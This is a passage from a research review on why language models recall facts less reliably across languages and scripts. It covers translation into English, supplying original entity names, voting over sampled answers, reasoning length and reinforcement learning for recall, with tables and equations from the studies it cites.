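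Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, compared English with the original language more directly. They selected about 3,900 factual multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests and translated them into English with Google Translate. Four models answered both versions and did better on the originals in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small in Arabic, which gained four to five points from translation. Translation evidently helps a model that is weak in the question's language, even when the questions are local.

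Kang and Kim also tried what they call language-to-thought prompting, which tells the model which language to think in. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

| Source of the questions | Original | Original, "think in English" | English translation | English translation, "think in" the original language, answer in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 71.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
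| Korean | 78.1 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Arabic | 83.8 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Telling the models to think in English lowered accuracy on the original questions for all four, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Telling them to think in the original language and answer in English raised accuracy on the translated questions. Kang and Kim conclude that recall works best when the language of thought matches the language of the knowledge.

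The direction of the effect fits this explanation, but the instruction recovered only 12% to 30% of what Gemini had lost through translation. If the language of thought were the main problem, the instruction should have recovered more, unless the model mostly ignored it. Some of the loss may instead come from the translations, because a question about Korean idiom or Chinese dress can lose the detail it depends on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give an example from M3Exam, a collection of real school exam questions, where the model can no longer find the answer to a question about a Swahili proverb once the question is translated.

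Accuracy alone hides how many facts move in each direction. Kang and Kim counted the questions that a model got right three times out of three in one language and wrong three times out of three in the other:

| Compared with English | Right only in English | Right only in the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 24 | 36 |
| Korean | 27 | 51 |
| Arabic | 95 | 42 |

Translating the Korean questions into English would fix 27 errors that the model makes consistently in Korean but not in English, and would introduce 51 new ones. For the Arabic questions, it would fix 95 and introduce 42. Even in Arabic, where translation clearly helps overall, the model would lose a substantial number of answers that it reliably gets right without translation.

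Whether translation helps or hurts depends on the model. On language and social science questions from M3Exam, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that translation helped Llama-2-70B in every language. It lowered the Chinese scores of Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, two models with strong Chinese, although it could still help them in other languages. *CulturALL* (2026), which tests everyday tasks that depend on local culture, reports 36.4% accuracy with English translations of the prompts, about eight points less than with the originals.

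### Is local knowledge easier to reach in the local language?

A model may have better access to local facts in Telugu but still score higher in English because it reads Telugu badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two effects with about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 13 languages. They used questions on local culture and neutral questions that need no local knowledge, each in English and in the local language. They then fitted the equation

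$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $\theta$ is the model's ability on that kind of question in that language, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The gap between local-language and English ability on neutral questions measures proficiency. Subtracting it from the same gap on local questions leaves an estimate of how much the local language helps with local knowledge.

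For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was −1.22 on neutral questions and −0.27 on local ones, a difference of 0.95 in favour of the local language. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 23% chance in Telugu or Nepali if the question were neutral and 43% if it were local. On the adjusted measure, the local language had the advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Without the adjustment, Chinese and French clearly did better than English on local questions, but for most other languages, translating into English was still the better choice.

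The direction of translation may inflate the 98%. Local exam writers wrote the cultural questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. The neutral questions come from a benchmark written in English and then translated. If translation always makes a question a little harder, it lowers English scores on the cultural questions and local-language scores on the neutral ones, and subtracting one gap from the other adds the two effects. Native speakers checked the English translations, which should limit the problem. A test with neutral questions written first in each local language would show how much of the advantage remains.

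*x1* (2026) reports that models trained to reason in the language associated with a culture mentioned fewer cultural facts in their reasoning than the models they started from, but more of those facts were accurate. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' account, although the training itself may also have changed what the models mention.

### Kazakh and Mongolian

In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) tested translate-then-answer on Kazakh and Mongolian, two languages with little training text. Eight models answered 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Thirty questions covered general facts, reasoning and technical subjects, and the other 20 covered Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped grade the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness, weighted equally.

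Translating the question into English raised the total score by only 0.4 points in Kazakh and 0.6 in Mongolian. Accuracy rose slightly more, from 65.5% to 67.1% in Kazakh and from 62.7% to 64.8% in Mongolian. Accuracy in English was 78.5%, so translation closed about an eighth of the gap in each language.

The average combines different effects, as the total scores show:

| Models | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, English route | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, English route |
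| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Beibitkhan suggests that the first five models gain nothing because they already work through English internally, whereas Qwen3 and DeepSeek benefit from the explicit steps. A simpler explanation is that the first five had little to gain, since they scored 92.2 in English, only four or five points above their scores when asked directly in the other two languages. Any mistranslation would offset part of that gain. The English route also produced much shorter answers, which may have lost points for completeness.

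The English route is limited by how well the model can write the answer in the original language. Aya Expanse scored 82.3 in English, but it often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh, and its Mongolian was garbled. Even with the English route, its scores in Kazakh and Mongolian were more than 60 points below its English score.

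## How much does supplying only the name in English or its original language recover?

One can supply only the name a question asks about, in English or in the language the fact came from, and leave the rest of the question untranslated. Adding the English name raised accuracy by 3 to 13 points on mostly well-known facts, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. On obscure local facts, giving large reasoning models the original name raised accuracy by only about two points when the question was in a different script.

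### One name in two scripts

Tobias Meister dubs Brad Pitt in German. In a Japanese question, his name becomes トビアス・マイスター, pronounced roughly "Tobiasu Maisutā". Most text about Meister is in German, so a model's knowledge of him is probably tied to the tokens of "Tobias Meister", none of which appear in the Japanese question. To use that knowledge, the model has to work out the Latin spelling, but the Japanese could also stand for "Maister" or "Meyster". If it guesses wrong, it may recall nothing, even if it can answer the same question in German. If the prompt supplies the right spelling, the model still has to recall that Meister dubs Brad Pitt.

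An experiment by Gopal and colleagues suggests that writing a name in Latin letters isn't enough to help a model recognise it. They had found that Qwen2.5-7B was much worse at recognising that two names referred to the same person when the names were in Devanagari than when they were in Latin letters. They then converted the Devanagari names with five automatic romanisation schemes, which cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but did not reliably improve accuracy. The schemes produced the name's usual Latin spelling less than 5% of the time, so the model probably needs a familiar spelling.

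As with Devanagari, Qwen answered "yes" too rarely when both names were in Malayalam script. It did so for only 5.3% of the matching pairs, compared with 48.8% in Latin script, but it gave a random matching pair a higher "yes" score than a random non-matching one 92.5% of the time. Recall is harder than this test because the question contains only one of the two spellings.

### Translating names to measure alignment

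In their work on entity-level alignment, Liu and colleagues measured how well models link names by having them translate the names. They tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A prompt gives three solved examples, such as フランス and "France", and then a new name, イギリス. The model passes if its output contains "United Kingdom". The researchers did this for the subject and the object of all 2,619 KLAR facts in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, they averaged the accuracy in the two directions:

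$$\text{Align}(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{ACC}_{l_1 \to l_2} + \text{ACC}_{l_2 \to l_1}}{2}$$

They then compared alignment with consistency, measured by the overlap in correct answers. Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects in every model.

A model that has read little Hebrew will be bad at both translating Hebrew names and recalling facts in Hebrew, so the correlation does not show that failing to link names causes the inconsistency. The pairs are also not independent, since one weak language affects 16 of them.

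Liu and colleagues also looked at individual facts and found that when a model could translate neither the subject nor the object in either direction, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10% of the time. They call alignment a prerequisite or bottleneck for consistency.

But such complete failures are rare in the multilingual models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they occurred in about 2,000 of the 356,000 combinations of a fact and a language pair. It failed to answer correctly in both languages in 142,000 combinations, so complete failures to link the names could account for at most about 2% of these. For the smallest OLMo model, trained mainly on English text, they could account for up to 46%.

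The count misses partial failures, though, because a fact counts as aligned if even one of the four translations succeeds. If a model can translate "Paris" into Japanese, the fact counts as aligned even if the model cannot read the Japanese name for France, which it needs for the question.

### Replacing the name or adding it

Changing the name in the question is a better test, and Liu and colleagues tried two prompts that do this. SubSub replaces the subject with its English name, so a Japanese question about the capital of France begins "Franceの首都は". SubInj keeps the Japanese name and adds the English one in brackets, as in "フランス (France) の首都は". The rest of the question stays in Japanese, and the answer has to be in Japanese too.

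The table shows the results for the smallest and largest model in each family, in percent and averaged over languages.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, SubSub | Accuracy, SubInj | Consistency, original | Consistency, SubSub | Consistency, SubInj |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51 | 56 | 58 | 51 | 56 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53 | 60 | 61 | 54 | 61 | 63 |
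| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 80 | 82 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48 | 51 | 54 | 49 | 52 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 68 | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 28 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 54 | 56 | 39 | 52 | 55 |

Across all 12 models, SubSub raised accuracy by about five percentage points and SubInj by about six. The gains were largest in languages with non-Latin scripts. These gains are net of any correct answers that became wrong, so the share of wrong answers each method corrected is unknown.

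In the three multilingual families, the gain shrinks as the models grow, because larger models are better at linking names on their own and benefit less from the English one. In OLMo, the gain from SubInj instead grows with model size, from 4 to 13 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that even the larger OLMo models have trouble linking a foreign name to its concept, and that only the larger ones have the capacity to use the English name well. The larger models can probably also recall more facts in English that they miss when given the foreign name.

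SubInj may do better than SubSub because it keeps the whole original question. Replacing the Japanese name with an English one might also lead the model to answer in English, which the scoring would count as wrong.

### Does the name have to be English?

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models, replacing the English names with Spanish and Japanese ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

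| Model | Original | English name added | Spanish name added | Japanese name added | Replaced by English name | Replaced by Japanese name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53 | 61 | 59 | 55 | 60 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 76 | 75 | 73 | 75 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 | 31 | 29 | 27 | 28 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 56 | 53 | 45 | 54 | 27 |

Adding a Japanese name gained at most two points, so most of the benefit does not come from simply having a second name. A Spanish name worked almost as well as an English one. Many Spanish names look like the English ones (*Francia*, for example), so a familiar Latin spelling may matter more than English itself.

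Replacing the name with its Japanese form lowered accuracy in every model, by 16 points in the largest OLMo. This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the correlation, because the researchers changed only the name, making it harder to link. Some of the drop could still come from models answering in Japanese when the question was in Spanish or Greek.

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers, in the language of the question and in six others. With either prompt, the answer ranked higher in all these languages, especially in the later layers. They conclude that the English name leads the model to process the question through English and improves its internal alignment. The ranks are consistent with this, but they had to improve near the end because the prompts made more of the final answers correct. The analysis also tracks the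 answer rather than the subject, so it does not directly show that the model represents フランス more like "France".

### English words beyond the name

KLAR questions in Indian languages show how much more a model can gain when other words are in English too. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) translated the KLAR questions into 18 Indian languages to build a test set called IndicKLAR. For 11 of these languages, they also wrote mixed versions, which keep the Indian language's grammar but use English for the content words, as many people in India do online. In an English-Hindi question about a capital, both the country and the word "capital" could be in English.

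Accuracy was up to 50 points below English on the ordinary questions, but only about 5 points below on average on the mixed questions. Writing the whole question in Latin letters without translating any of it helped much less. This agrees with Gopal and colleagues' result on automatic romanisation and extends it to complete questions.

The gains are far larger than those from SubInj, but without a version that changes only the name, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the name. Some of the models scored close to 10% in Assamese and Telugu, so they may have needed help with the rest of the question at least as much as with the name. If English answers also count as correct for the mixed questions, the model doesn't have to write the answer in Assamese either.

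### The script gap in reasoning models

Large reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, usually in English, and this gives them a chance to work out the original name. They still have trouble with names in other scripts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, studied five of them on ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, the two tests of local facts. They used a regression to find out which differences between the language of the question and the language of the fact go with wrong answers. In simplified form, their equation is

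$$P(\text{correct}) = \alpha + \beta_B B + \beta_S S + \beta_F F + \beta_L L + \text{model} + \text{source language}$$

where $B$ is the model's score on Belebele in the language of the question, between 0 and 1, which measures how well it reads that language. The other three variables are 1 or 0, depending on whether the two languages share a script ($S$), belong to the same family ($F$) or are the same language ($L$). The last two terms allow for better models and easier sets of questions.

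On ECLeKTic, $\beta_S$ was 0.121, meaning that a model that reads two languages equally well is about 12 points more likely to answer correctly in the one that shares a script with the source language. On MultiLoKo, the difference was 13 points. Being in the same family, or even being the same language, made no significant difference once the equation included script. That last result needs some caution because a question in the source language always shares its script, so the effects of language and script are hard to separate.

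The translated questions may account for part of the script effect. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that a rare name may have no agreed spelling in another script, so a translated question can be ambiguous or wrong. The Belebele score does not correct for this, because its passages and questions are in the same language, so the model never has to connect a name with a spelling from outside the passage.

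### Starting the reasoning with the original name

Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether names are part of the problem by supplying them in the question's source language. They used Gemini 3 Pro to pick out the key names in the source-language version of each question. They then made the tested model's reasoning begin with a phrase such as "Okay, the key entity of the question in its source language is", followed by the name.

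An opening like this could help even without the name, by directing the model to where the question came from. The control prefix therefore uses the same words but stops before the name, leaving the model to fill in its own guess. The difference in results between the two prefixes shows how much supplying the correct name helps beyond that guess.

The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic, in percent, for questions in a different script from the source language and for questions in the same script.

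| Model | Script | Original prompt | Control prefix | Prefix with the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Different | 18.5 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Same | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Different | 26.0 | 26.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Same | 32.8 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Different | 22.6 | 22.6 | 24.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Same | 29.6 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

Bandarkar and colleagues report that the name added 2.1 points on average when the scripts differed (2.0 using the rounded figures in the table) and 0.5 when they matched. Names often keep their spelling within one script, so the prefix adds little there. This pattern is consistent with linking names across scripts being part of the problem.

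### What the name gives away

Both studies gave the model the correct name, so it didn't have to find the name itself. Liu and colleagues took the names from the dataset, and Bandarkar and colleagues took them from the original version of the question. A Japanese speaker who doesn't know how to spell Meister couldn't supply that name. The gains therefore measure how much models lose by failing to link names across languages, and a system that had to find the names itself would probably gain less.

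The name usually does not contain the answer, so the model still has to recall, for example, that Meister dubs Brad Pitt. The Preconsa district is an exception because its name includes its builder's name. The same can happen in KLAR questions that ask who developed or manufactured a product, since product names can include the company's name.

The original name can also hint at where a fact comes from. A name in Hebrew letters suggests the fact is from Israel, while the control prefix gives no such hint. Diskind and colleagues found that naming the source language in the prompt gave better results on ECLeKTic than going through English, so the hint may help. Starting the reasoning with a different name from the same language would show how much of the two points comes from the hint.

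### Teaching a model to work out the name

Bandarkar and colleagues also tried training models to find the original name themselves. They had Gemini write questions with unusual or distorted names, along with reasoning about what the original name might be. The model being trained then rewrote this reasoning in its own words, so that it would learn the approach and not Gemini's style.

One example is a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out. In its reasoning, the model decides that the word doesn't sound right, considers a phonetic misspelling, and arrives at the video game series *The Legend of Zelda*. The researchers quickly checked some examples and found Gemini's answers valid. They didn't need the answers to be right, though, because they wanted to teach the habit of questioning a name rather than teach facts.

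They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 599 examples and Qwen3-30B on 387, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Afterwards, the models began their reasoning by considering possible original names. Accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 20.6% to 21.6% for GPT-OSS and from 18.1% to 18.9% for Qwen. On MultiLoKo questions in a different script from the source, it rose from 21.6% to 22.3% for GPT-OSS and from 21.1% to 21.7% for Qwen. When the scripts matched, the gains were only 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively.

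GPT-OSS scored 22.2% on ECLeKTic when given the actual name, 1.6 points above its original score. With only the control prefix, an unfinished sentence, it scored 21.2%, so the prefix achieved more than a third of that gain without any training. Training achieved more than half of it. These differences are small enough that another run could easily change the order. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so training on ordinary reasoning might have helped as much. These results are not enough to judge fine-tuning for consistent answers more generally.

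### Why the gains are so small

The two points are probably not on the same scale as the script gap of 12 or 13, so the difference in size may be misleading. When Bandarkar and colleagues standardise the variables in their regression, the constant term should equal the models' average accuracy. On ECLeKTic it is 45%, whereas the three models in the prefix experiment scored only 21% to 28%. The two analyses seem to differ in how they scored answers or which questions they included.

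Comparing the gain with the gap in the prefix experiment itself is safer. With the control prefix, the models scored 5.5 to 7.5 points lower when the scripts differed. Supplying the name recovered 25% of that difference for GPT-OSS, 28% for GLM and 38% for Qwen.

The rest of the gap must have other causes. The models may already have worked out many of the easier names in their reasoning, in which case supplying them changes nothing. When a model has learned a fact only from Hebrew sentences, a Hebrew name in the middle of English reasoning may not be enough for it to recall the fact. The model also has to write its answer in the script of the question, and the answer is often another rare name.

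Differences in the facts probably explain much of the contrast with Liu and colleagues. More than half of the KLAR questions ask about official languages, capitals or continents, which a model can probably answer in English, so identifying the country is usually enough. ECLeKTic's facts are far more obscure, and Qwen3-235B answered only a third of the questions even when the scripts matched. In most of its errors, the model was probably missing more than the name.

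The models and prompts also differ. Liu and colleagues tested much smaller models that answered without reasoning first, and they compared the English name with an unchanged question, not with a control. In their multilingual families, the gain from SubInj had already fallen to three to five points in the largest models. That is 4% to 7% of the starting score, no more than the 7% to 10% that reasoning models gained from the original name on questions in a different script. SubInj still corrected a larger share of errors, 11% to 17% compared with 2% to 3%. Testing the same reasoning models on ECLeKTic questions with English names added would show how much of that difference comes from the facts.

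## How much do repeated sampling and longer reasoning recover on their own?

Some of the gain from translating a question into English may come from the extra text the model writes, regardless of language. Letting a model answer several times or reason for longer, without asking it to change languages, shows how much extra computation recovers on its own. On English questions, even meaningless text before the answer can raise accuracy by 6 to 10 points. There is less evidence from other languages, partly because reasoning models often switch to English unprompted.

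### Scattered answers and settled errors

A model that answers the same question ten times often gives several different answers. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to separate two kinds of cross-lingual error. It compares answers in a fact's source language with answers in other languages. An error is biased if the model settles on a different answer in the other language, and unbiased if it still favours the same answer but gives it less often, while its remaining answers vary.

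One of their examples is the year in which Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, began. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year, 1992, when asked in Hindi, but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. With invented counts, ten answers in each language might look like this:

| | Ten answers | Share correct | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 1992 nine times, 1990 once | 90% | 1992 |
| Hebrew, unbiased error | 1992 five times; 1985, 1989, 1994, 1996 and 2001 once each | 50% | 1992 |
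| Hebrew, biased error | 1987 six times, 1992 twice, 1985 and 1990 once each | 20% | 1987 |

Voting, which keeps the most common answer, fixes the unbiased error but not the biased one. Error is unbiased here if the Hebrew answers centre on the Hindi answer, even if the Hindi answer is wrong. If the model favoured 1990 in Hindi, voting in Hebrew would at best produce 1990.

The formal model describes how the answers $\hat{y}_s$ in the source language and $\hat{y}_t$ in the other language arise:

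$$\hat{y}_s \sim \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_s z_s), \qquad \hat{y}_t \sim \begin{cases} \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_t z_s) & \text{with probability } \pi \text{ (unbiased)} \\ \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_t z_b) & \text{with probability } 1-\pi \text{ (biased)} \end{cases}$$

The vector $z_s$ holds a score for every possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top answer in $z_b$ differs from the top answer in $z_s$. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$ set how far the top answer stands out from the rest, and $\pi$ is the share of questions without bias. For these questions, Piratla and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the model gives its favoured answer in the other language:

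$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-p_s}{p_s}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities of the favoured answer in the two languages, $m$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma = \alpha_t / \alpha_s$. Suppose there are ten possible answers, the model gives the right one 90% of the time in Hindi, and $\gamma$ is one half. The bound for Hebrew is then 50%. Even at 50%, with the other nine answers equally likely, a vote over ten Hebrew answers would pick the right one about nine times in ten. If the model is 99% sure in Hindi, the bound rises to 77%.

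### Are the errors mostly scatter?

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from ECLeKTic and a version of the MMLU exam questions with answer options in a mixture of languages. As they combined more samples, the answers in different languages became more similar. The researchers estimated $\pi$ at about 0.9 on ECLeKTic and 0.95 on MMLU, and concluded that cross-lingual gaps are mostly due to unbiased error.

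The estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because $\pi$ is a share of all questions, including those the model answers equally well in both languages. On ECLeKTic, the models were only 4 to 13 points less accurate outside the source language. If 10% of the questions have a biased answer, those questions alone could account for most of the gap. The ECLeKTic estimate also relies on average embeddings (vectors that represent an answer's meaning) pooled over eleven languages, so opposite biases in two languages could cancel out.

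Voting also makes any noisy set of answers more consistent, so greater agreement between languages after voting is hard to interpret without comparing it to agreement within the same language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured both with AI agents that use tools. Voting over five runs raised agreement between votes in the same language by 0.07 to 0.08, but agreement between languages by only about 0.05.

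The ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year provide more direct evidence. As Piratla and colleagues combined more answers, accuracy outside the source language rose. For three of four models, it eventually no longer differed significantly from accuracy in the source language. But only about 70 questions, 18% of the test, ask for a year, so a remaining gap of several points could easily go undetected.

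Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, is not a substitute for voting. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986, while its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7. Without randomness at each token, the model can commit early to a line of reasoning that ends in the wrong year.

### Adding translations to the prompt

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce the scatter with translations. Their Translation Ensemble puts the question and up to five translations of it into one prompt, and the model answers once. They left out translations in the source language's script to avoid giving away the original spelling of names. Their other method averages over samples, and neither method uses paraphrases in the same language.

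The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic in percent. The last three columns are for questions outside the source language.

| Model | Source language | Direct answer | Through English | With five translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 35.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 62.5 |
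| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 42.4 | 42.9 |

The five translations raised accuracy by 4 to 12 points, at least half of each model's gap with the source language. Piratla and colleagues' headline figures use ECLeKTic's stricter score, which also requires a correct answer in the source language. On that score, DeepSeek rose from 23.7 to 35.7, a relative gain of about 50%. The other models had relative gains of 8% to 13%.

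DeepSeek's gain is weak evidence about scatter, because translating the question into English raised its score slightly more, to 36.2. For the other four models, translating into English barely helped, but the five translations added 4 to 5.5 points, so these models must have benefited from something other than English alone.

The translations may add information about names, since they come from the dataset and give each name in several correct spellings. In a separate test, Piratla and colleagues wrote the names as they appear in the source language and changed nothing else in the question. This closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models, about twice the share that Bandarkar and colleagues recovered in reasoning models. The answers could well vary because the model fails to recognise a name, in which case better spelling and more samples would partly fix the same errors.

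Extra translations can also lower scores. When the fact came from Hebrew and the question was in Indonesian, or the reverse, the stricter score fell for four of six models, including from 46.6 to 31.0 for GPT-5. This subset is small, but GPT-5's drop is large enough to make the method a risky default for such languages.

### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 2019 if it answers immediately and 2018, the correct year, if it reasons first, even though the question requires no deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and two sets of 1,000 English questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

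They first let each model answer every question up to 100 times and counted the questions it got right at least once. The count was higher with reasoning on, in some cases nearly twice as high. With reasoning, the models therefore reached answers that they rarely or never produced through repeated sampling without it. Reasoning did not help more on questions that need several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a question into parts is probably not the main reason it helps.

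Longer reasoning may help because every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it has to answer, whatever the token's content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. But on SimpleQA-Verified, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

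With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so filler accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. Filler accounts for a smaller share of the gain when the model has many attempts, which suggests the content of the reasoning matters too.

Gekhman and colleagues propose that recalling related facts primes the model to recall the answer. They extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the answer. With reasoning turned off, the model found more correct answers when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of the same length.

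In one case, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla, and with meaningless text, it named the seventh king. With a list of the earlier kings, it correctly answered Birendra. A list of facts can mention the right answer in another context, which might make it easier to guess. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the lists still helped, but less.

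Priming also has a cost, because the model can invent the facts it uses. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with web search and compared reasoning that contained only correct facts with reasoning that contained at least one false one:

| Questions | Correct answers, all facts correct | Correct answers, at least one false fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

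Hard questions probably cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so these differences overstate the harm. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference was much smaller, but attempts with false facts still did worse. Selecting only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy by about three points on each test. But that selection relies on web search, so the gain would not come from the model alone.

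Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that models encode but cannot recall directly.

### When more thinking stops helping

Turning reasoning on helps more than making it longer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models, again with English questions. On SimpleQA, the two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they did not improve further at 2,048. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed.

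Longer reasoning also made some models answer questions they would otherwise have declined. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined before. Zhao and colleagues describe one case in which the model's reasoning first gives "maybe in 2005" as the date a researcher received an award, then adds made-up supporting details until it expresses fair confidence.

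They also give a theoretical limit:

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

where $A$ is the correct answer to question $c$, $\hat{R}$ is the final response and $\hat{p}$ is the trained model. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However often a model samples or however long it reasons, its response can't contain more information about the answer than its weights do. The same applies when the model translates the question itself. If it has learned nothing about someone's birthday, more computation will not help. If it has learned something, the inequality allows a gain but does not say how large it will be.

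### Training a model to recall better

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers mostly use it to improve reasoning in maths and programming. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) suspected that models trained this way do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall in all four models they tested, by 0.8 points on average, but lowered maths scores in three of them.

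They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and rewarded it for correct answers without judging its reasoning. In the score below, an answer is correct if it contains a reference answer.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning on its own correct reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
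| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The gains on the other three tests are better evidence of improved recall than the gain on TriviaQA, but they are much smaller, and the SimpleQA gain is not statistically significant. After training, the model's reasoning was only slightly longer and not visibly better. Often the model just stated the right answer sooner.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) objects that Ma and Hewitt's experiment does not separate the effect of better access to stored knowledge from the effect of exposure to the training data. In the paper's own experiment, a model was trained on rare facts and tested on common facts that involved different relations. The model recalled common facts it could not state before, and the training facts could hardly have taught it these.

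In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning, rewarding them for correct answers. They excluded test questions about facts that appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the other two models gained 13 and 14 points. The average relative gain across tests was about 27%. Voting over 32 answers from the models before this training helped only marginally.

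Voting did poorly because the models' most common answer was usually wrong on the questions they failed, even in English. If Hebrew answers scatter around the English answer, as Piratla and colleagues propose, voting could raise Hebrew accuracy to the English level but would not correct these errors.

The right answer was often among a model's rarer ones. Trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as untrained ones did with 16 or 32, and by 256 attempts the gap had largely closed. Among questions a model had failed before training, training fixed about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of its 128 sampled answers had been right, but only 6% to 13% of those where none had. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it already knows. Some correct answers among 256 attempts will be lucky guesses, but luck would not explain why the trained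 model gives correct answers in its first one or two attempts.

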